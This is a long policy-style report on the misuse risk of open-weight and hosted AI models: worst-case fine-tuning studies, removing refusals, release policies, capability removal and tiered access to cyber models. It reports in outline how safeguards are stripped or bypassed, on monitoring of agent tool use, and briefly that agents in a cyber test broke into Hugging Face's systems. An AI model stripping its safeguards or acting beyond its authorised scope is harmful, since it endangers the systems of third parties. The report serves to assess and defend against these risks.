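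These counts are a poor measure of danger. Many of the models are near-copies of one another, some are too small to help with anything difficult, and both safety researchers and criminals use them. But because these models exist, an attacker who wants an unguarded model rarely has to make one. The danger then depends mainly on how capable the best available model was before its safeguards were removed.

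### Undetected misuse and the number of attempts

The network attacks described here all used commercial AI services, perhaps more because such misuse is easier to detect than because attackers prefer those services. A provider can search its own logs, but when someone runs a modified model on a private machine, nobody else has logs to search. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring.

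Nobody knows what share of attacks investigators detect with hosted models or with modified open ones, so we can't tell from the number of known cases which kind of model does more harm. In a hypothetical example, investigators know of ten attacks with each kind. If they detect half of the attacks with hosted models and 1% of those with modified open models, the true totals are 20 and 1,000.

Even a provider's own records are incomplete. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* explains that the analysis covered only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. About two thirds had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. The dramatic cases in Anthropic's reports are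 therefore unusual even among the misuse it detects. Some attackers also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, so their activity appears to be the customers' own. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign this way for a month.

The lack of known cyberattacks with Fable 5 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Its safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have found the older models good enough. The model was also publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period Anthropic's report covers, which left little time for a campaign to develop and for investigators to find it.

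Failed attempts are the largest gap in the record. Someone who asks a small unguarded model for help with an attack, gets useless advice and gives up will not appear in any case report. To estimate *p*₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds, researchers need to count these failures too. The 2025 espionage campaign, which succeeded against a handful of roughly 30 targets, is one of the few cases with even a rough count of attempts, and that count covers only the targets of a single well-organised group.

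## How developers test and decide on open-weight releases

A developer can't take back an open-weight model after release, and attackers can cheaply remove its refusals. The developer therefore has to judge the risk before release as if the safeguards were already gone. This means estimating *p*₁, the success rate with an unguarded model, in the formula for added harm.

Developers have often measured how frequently a model refuses unsafe requests, which is easier than measuring what it can do once its safeguards are removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google and Meta assessed earlier open releases this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows why refusal rates can mislead. The released version scored zero on a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. A version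 that OpenAI's researchers had trained to comply and to be good at biology scored higher than human experts.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, and ran it with OpenAI's own tools, which were better than most attackers would have.

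The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

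Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to use a web browser while answering, and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 trained not to refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
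|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on making a biological weapon | Lower | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

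These comparisons probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because the researchers didn't give those models the same malicious training. A fairer comparison is between the ordinary gpt-oss, without a browser, and the ordinary versions of the other models. On most tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

The cybersecurity training, which used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional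 set. An attacker might make that many tries on a private copy of the software, but would risk detection on a live system.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the tests and it rarely found anything useful online. It failed mainly because it was a poor agent that wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

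The limited cybersecurity result therefore depended on the model's general weakness, and a more capable agent with the same training might have done far better. Sixteen months later, two of OpenAI's hosted models, running without their cyber safeguards, took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in every completed run. Even if malicious fine-tuning added little to an earlier model, a developer can't assume that a later one is safe to release.

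OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used the test results to answer two questions before deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. The comparison with other open models suggested that the release would add little biological risk.

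The first question concerns absolute risk and the second concerns marginal risk, so OpenAI's case for release didn't rest entirely on what its rivals had published. However, the margin for absolute risk was not large. OpenAI judged o3 below High, but in July 2025 it had begun treating another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged the moving-baseline problem and warned that even small open models might eventually reach High.

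### Inkling and GLM-5.2

Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar approach with its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Because Inkling was not among the world's most capable models, the lab mainly asked whether it would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, or how easy it was to customise, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

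The company tested Inkling's knowledge of dangerous subjects and its ability to apply that knowledge. It also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI tested the model for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. In the internal tests, Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk.

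How reassuring this conclusion is depends on the models Inkling was compared with. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports that Inkling's weights were available at its debut on 15 July. Thinking Machines explained its decision 16 days later, too late for critics of its reasoning to prevent the release.

The non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with two hosted models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

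GLM-5.2's safety gap was close to zero because its weights contained hardly any safeguards to remove. An attacker would therefore have gained little by stripping its refusals, at least for tasks like these. Nearly all the danger came from releasing a capable model with so few safeguards. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

| Model | Who led the assessment | Main comparison | Finding |
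|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Its developer, before release | o3 and three open models | Mostly below o3, and at most slightly ahead of other open models |
| Inkling | Its developer, with outside testers before release | Existing open models | No material added risk |
| GLM-5.2 | An outside non-profit | Two leading hosted models | A few months behind, with no refusals |

A model that is about as capable as other open-weight models sounds harmless, even though it may be only months behind the best hosted ones. Developers have good reason to report how a model compares with both groups, because the first comparison shows what a release adds for attackers and the second gives a better idea of how dangerous the model is.

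### What developers' tests can miss

A worst-case test measures only the most dangerous version of a model that the testers managed to build. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave their models fairly simple tools. Attackers can add specialised software or combine several models. Booz Allen's comparison of 18 models showed how much cheap attack software can improve a weak model's results. Attackers can also keep working on the same weights for years, using methods that didn't exist at the time of the test.

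The result also depends on the quality of the tester's training tools. OpenAI could make a serious attempt at malicious fine-tuning because it has some of the best tools in the industry. If a small company tries with poor data and little computing power, its model may look safe only because the attempt was weak. A failed attempt is reassuring only if the testers were at least as capable as the likely attackers.

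Most of the questions in OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps on the way to a weapon, so a high score doesn't prove that a novice could make one. A model with a low score may still have an ability that nobody thought to test. The study also covered only misuse. It did not test whether gpt-oss would harm people on its own initiative when running as an agent, which Apollo Research did examine in Inkling.

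The developer also has a commercial interest in the outcome of its safety tests. Outside testers help, but they usually depend on the developer for early access and have limited time. SaferAI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2 because the weights were already public, but by then its findings could no longer affect the release. For an independent evaluation to affect a release, the developer must let outsiders test the weights before release and delay publication if they find a problem.

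### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that set out when it would withhold a model's weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a model to one of three tiers for each area instead of using an overall benchmark ranking.

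| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, testing without service safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

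A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable, based on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Suppose a model is better at cyberattacks than any other open model but weaker than the leading hosted ones, and is unremarkable in the other three areas. It would be rated L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. DeepSeek would need a red-line analysis of the cyber risk before publishing the weights, even if the model's average score were mediocre.

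DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model on its own service and whether to publish the weights, so a model cleared for the service doesn't automatically qualify for open release, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters it uses on its service. About a week before DeepSeek published this policy, Concordia AI published a shutdown test of a DeepSeek model that showed how much those filters can affect an agent's behaviour.

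Testing a model with the service's filters off is a good start, but an attacker can also remove the refusals from the weights. A DeepSeek model that still refused during the test could look much safer than the version that circulated a week after release. OpenAI's method is a better guide to the worst case because the company removes the refusals and then tries to increase the model's dangerous abilities.

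DeepSeek measures its models against the competition, which opens its policy to the moving-baseline objection. The policy reduces this problem by always requiring a red-line analysis for a model that matches or exceeds the best open model, and the red lines don't depend on what rivals have released. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also records a model's contribution to cumulative risk alongside its marginal contribution. The weak point is L1, because if a careless competitor published a very dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish anything slightly weaker without a red-line analysis.

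L3 may also apply less often than the attention to it suggests. An open model that trails the leading hosted models in every risk area does not reach L3, so the committee's decisions at L2 would matter more in practice. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek promised to keep its safety evaluation teams independent of the teams that manage releases. But it set no fixed numerical limits and did not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a margin was adequate.

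The policy's status is also unclear. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, one day after publishing it.

### Releasing a model in stages

DeepSeek's tiers lead to a decision about releasing the weights, while a staged release delays that decision until the developer has seen how people use the model. In Thinking Machines Lab's plan, a developer first gives a limited group access to the hosted model, then opens it to the public with monitoring, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. The developer can also offer hosted fine-tuning before publishing the weights, because the provider can still withdraw access.

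In a staged release, defenders with early access can look for flaws and fix them before attackers have the same model. Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internals and find out how easily its safeguards fail. The developer can monitor public access to see what people try to do with the model, though malicious users may behave better while they know the company is watching.

Thinking Machines made Inkling's weights available from the first day instead of releasing the model in public stages. If the company's low estimate of the risk was right, this is consistent with its principle of choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. But Inkling's release provides little evidence about how well staged release works. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process.

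In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose industry-wide tiers of openness. A developer would have to show credible evidence that it could manage a model's risks before making the model more open. They want safety institutes and outside experts to help set the thresholds, and governments to enforce them. The proposal is stricter than Thinking Machines' plan because the company that wants to release a model wouldn't be the only judge.

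A shared standard would also deal with a problem no company can solve alone. Özcan and colleagues point out that even if one company decides a model is too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one after very little testing. They also argue against treating all open models alike. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. Requiring a full worst-case study of the smallest ones would cost a lot and probably reveal little.

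### The case for openness

Much of what researchers know about safeguards comes from open-weight models. Researchers needed access to the weights to find the internal direction associated with refusal and to run the attacks in TamperBench. If only companies could examine their models, outsiders would have to rely on the companies' claims about how well the safeguards worked.

Open models also help people whom a hosted service might refuse or cut off. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals obstructed SaferAI and would have obstructed a defender who needed to test an attack. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access to the model that evening. Nobody could have cut off people running a downloaded model on their own machines in this way.

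Thinking Machines worries that a few laboratories will control the technology if nobody releases the weights of strong models. The economic benefits of open release are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national GDP, but acknowledge that there is little evidence specific to open-weight AI.

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks people overstate the defensive benefits. He argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. This is a strong objection to publishing the most capable cyber models without warning, but a weaker one to publishing smaller models or staging releases. Scientists can learn a lot about refusals from an 8-billion-parameter model. Defenders are in a harder position because the models most useful to them are often also the most useful to attackers.

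### Removing the dangerous ability itself

Developers would face an easier choice if they could publish a model that was generally capable but lacked dangerous knowledge. An attacker who removed its refusals would then gain little. Developers can try to build such a model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by removing the knowledge after training.

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats and about as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a serious limit for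 agents, because an agent with a search engine may be able to find and read the missing documents.

OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biological data. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biological data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biological ability. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model may still learn a fact when half the copies are removed from its training data but has to infer it when all of them are.

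Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model may be able to use general reasoning to recover what the developer filtered out of its training data. Filtering would then work best for small models, which are the least worrying, and become less effective as models improve. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has published a test of *Deep Ignorance*'s approach on a model anywhere near the size of the largest open ones.

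Chinese developers have begun to limit the cybersecurity material in their models' training data. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent similarly limited the cyber material in Hy4's training to defensive content.

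In cybersecurity, attack is difficult to separate from defence. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) reports that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems but kept tasks on finding and fixing software flaws. Attackers also have to find flaws, and a good programmer can often work out how to exploit one. Tencent's own tests found no sign that Hy4 posed a heightened cyber risk, and the company promised to publish a safety report with the weights.

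Removing a dangerous ability from a finished model would be more convenient, since developers often discover such abilities only by testing the model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether existing methods could remove one ability, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related abilities intact. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of geography and film directors and the ability to program in Perl, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

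One method damaged two models' ability to complete statements about geography, but it only hid some of the facts. When the researchers gave the models possible answers and asked whether each was correct, the models still ranked the right answer first for every fact tested in all eight runs with the deepest edits. A developer who only asked direct questions might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

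Programming skill was difficult to remove without damaging other abilities. When Proud and Fram edited a model's whole network, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right point. In another set of five runs, three damaged the model's skill in a related programming language too much before they had removed enough of its Perl skill. Edits to a single layer caused less damage, but eight training examples were enough to restore at least half of the lost ability.

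Researchers found that some gentle edits meant to remove knowledge from a model were partly undone when they saved the model in the lower-precision format that developers usually publish. A developer could therefore test a model that seemed to lack the knowledge and release a version that still had it. Testing the exact file that people will download would guard against this.

Results from testing forgetting methods on small models and harmless facts may not carry over to a large model's knowledge of weapons. But the methods' failures are consistent with those of tamper-resistant training, and Proud and Fram conclude that forgetting methods can't yet justify an open release by themselves. Filtering the data before training is currently better supported by evidence. A developer who finds a dangerous ability after training may have to retrain the model or keep the weights private.

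### The lag behind hosted models

How much a developer achieves by keeping weights private depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged behind closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the consensus in Silicon Valley, which was informed opinion rather than a measurement, was that the leading Chinese open models were roughly six months behind the leading American ones.

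A six-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every four to seven months, as METR has reported for earlier periods, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long. The lag may also vary by subject. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks, but Webster cites an analysis by the US and UK governments that rated recent Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones at offensive cyber work. The governments may have compared them with stronger models than SaferAI did.

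When open models lag only a little behind hosted ones, restrictions on a hosted model mostly delay wider access to its dangerous abilities. If a company limits such an ability to vetted defenders, they may have about half a year to fix the most important flaws before an open model with similar ability appears. That delay is useful if defenders act during it, but much less useful for a danger that society can't fix in six months, such as poor defences against a new pathogen.

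How well restrictions on open weights work depends on the few leading developers. Attackers can turn to a better model when a weaker developer withholds its own, but when the developer of the best open model withholds it, they have to wait for someone else to catch up. Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi's cyber training could therefore matter more than similar decisions by a dozen smaller companies. It could also widen open models' lag in cyber ability, even if they kept pace with closed models at everything else.

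Governments can also intervene. Webster thinks Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far judged that the benefits outweigh the risks. Chinese officials may also expect American companies to encounter any new danger first, which would give China time to react. That would work only if the American companies noticed the danger and told others about it. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly cover some hosted models but no open ones.

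### The EU rule on people who modify models

The European Union places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much the original training used, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount, which for the most capable models is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

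Removing safeguards can take far less computing power than this limit. Training on a token takes about as much computing power in ordinary fine-tuning as in initial training, so a third of the original computing power corresponds to roughly a third of the original tokens. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the limit at around 5 trillion. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards of models in this family with 51 examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens and the training went through them ten times, the total would be about half a million tokens, or a ten-millionth of the limit. Refusal ablation, which needs no training, would use even less computing power.

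The Commission had a sensible reason to set a high limit, since thousands of businesses adapt open models for ordinary purposes and few of them could carry out a provider's duties. But the limit is based on the computing power used to change a model, and removing safeguards takes very little. The rule therefore leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on their models.

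A rule that covered safeguard removal would have to consider how the modified model behaves, for example whether it still refuses requests that the original refused. Anonymous uploaders are hard to find, so regulators would probably have more success enforcing the rule against the platforms that host the modified models.

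## Access to hosted models by capability and by user

The developer of a hosted model can add stronger safeguards when the model reaches a capability threshold, then lift some of them for users it has vetted. In the formula for added harm, the default safeguards keep *p*₁ low for the general public, and vetting keeps *N* small among the users for whom *p*₁ is high.

Limiting access to models by capability goes back to 2019, when OpenAI, fearing misuse, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. From 2023, leading developers turned such one-off judgements into standing policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies set capability thresholds in advance and commit the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one.

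### Anthropic's two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By 9 June the company thought it had them, and it released a single underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also planned a version for biologists. Anthropic described the three arrangements at the launch:

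| Version | Users | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | On | On |
| Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers | Lifted | On |
| Version for biology research | A small number of life scientists | On | Lifted |

It makes sense to lift safeguards only in the field a user works in. A bank's security team, for example, doesn't need help with biological viruses.

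Fable 5's safeguards are mostly classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the service tells the user. The same happens when they detect distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. An attacker who sets off a classifier therefore gets only Opus 4.8's answer, so *p*₁ falls to the weaker model's level.

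Anthropic reported that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected some users much more than others. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, while a lawyer might never notice the classifiers. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It broadened the block because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, despite having no specific training for the task. That ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

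Most blocked requests are probably harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions are malicious, and that the classifiers intervene in 5% of all sessions, including 99% of the malicious ones. They would stop 990 malicious sessions and interrupt about 49,000 harmless ones, so 98% of the interruptions would be false alarms. All of these numbers except the 5% rate are invented, but the same problem arises whenever attackers are rare and a developer wants to miss very few of them.

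The classifiers did well in tests before the launch. When nobody tried to evade them, they prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, both versions went offline until the end of the month because of the dispute over Amazon's bypass.

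Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. Investigators need these records to piece together attacks spread across many innocent-looking requests. Other users lose some privacy as a result. Anthropic promised to log staff access to the data, not to train new models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

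The company kept this split when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, the old ones blocked many harmless requests. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, while the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests.

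Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Claude's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Anthropic limits what these customers can do with the model instead of vetting them for general use. This restriction probably prevents most agentic attacks, though a list of flaws could still help someone who scanned another company's code.

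### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI introduced its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the scheme began with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited form of partnership for organisations. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that was less likely to refuse security work. Under the scheme, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), defenders should get broad access, but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

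By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a task in which the user first asks for code that exploits a published software flaw, then asks the model to try it on a live system.

| Access level | Writing the exploit | Trying it on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Blocked or refused, sometimes with an offer of safer help | Not shown |
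| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Wrote the code for a practice server | Refused, and offered defensive checks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Built the tool and broke into a test server |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The differences in the table therefore come almost entirely from the safeguards. Users with trusted access still couldn't get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

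In August the company reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the service's cyber guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's refusal training in place. Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained both to refuse less and to do better at some specialised security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates for a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or combining several flaws into one attack:

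| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer guardrails let through almost none of these requests, because the model itself still refused. Removing them mattered much more for ordinary security work. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% for demonstration exploits and from 8% to 66% for simulated attacks. These figures measure willingness rather than success. How much someone gains by removing a safeguard therefore depends on which other safeguards cover the same task.

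### The first Critical rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its next model, Astra, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. Either of two abilities is enough for the rating:

- finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and writing working exploits for them, without human help
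- planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal

The evidence included two long tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

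A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model this capable could do serious damage even if no malicious user ever had access to it. OpenAI had recently experienced this problem when agents running one of its cyber tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back one large training run until 28 August.

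OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and monitored all internal work in which the model used tools. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it alerts a person who can stop the work. Before staff could use Astra widely as a programming agent, it had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI paused any internal work that didn't meet these requirements.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor checked its tool use for unauthorised actions. The company also applied a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considered high-risk, so a user's record can reduce access as well as increase it.

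By late November the rules for reduced refusals depended heavily on the model. The next table follows OpenAI's guide for Daybreak users.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, except for some users in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
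| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue access could therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, but not from either version of Astra. Red is open only to organisations, although in August OpenAI had offered both tiers to approved individuals.

The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, and OpenAI also rates it Critical. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company at first limited access to a few approved customers because of the danger of misuse. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared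 with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same surrounding software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began to fix them.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, adds that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious about users' intentions. OpenAI therefore did not simply remove the model's restraints. A security agent needs to be willing to attack the systems its user names but no others, and refusal training that blocks all attacks can't produce this behavior.

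Google DeepMind has a similar policy. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Under a September 2025 update, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before it launches a model that has reached one of these levels. Google has also restricted access by user. In April 2025, it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations and researchers. This only loosely parallels Mythos 5, because Sec-Gemini was a specialised tool rather than a general model with some safeguards lifted.

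### Blocked work and the choice of users

Many defenders have complained that the safeguards obstruct them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates for security work across the leading models. The developers don't really dispute this. Anthropic called Fable 5's classifiers stricter than ideal, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

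The non-profit SecureBio measured the trade-off in biology. The safeguards on OpenAI's Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so roughly half as many got through. They also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

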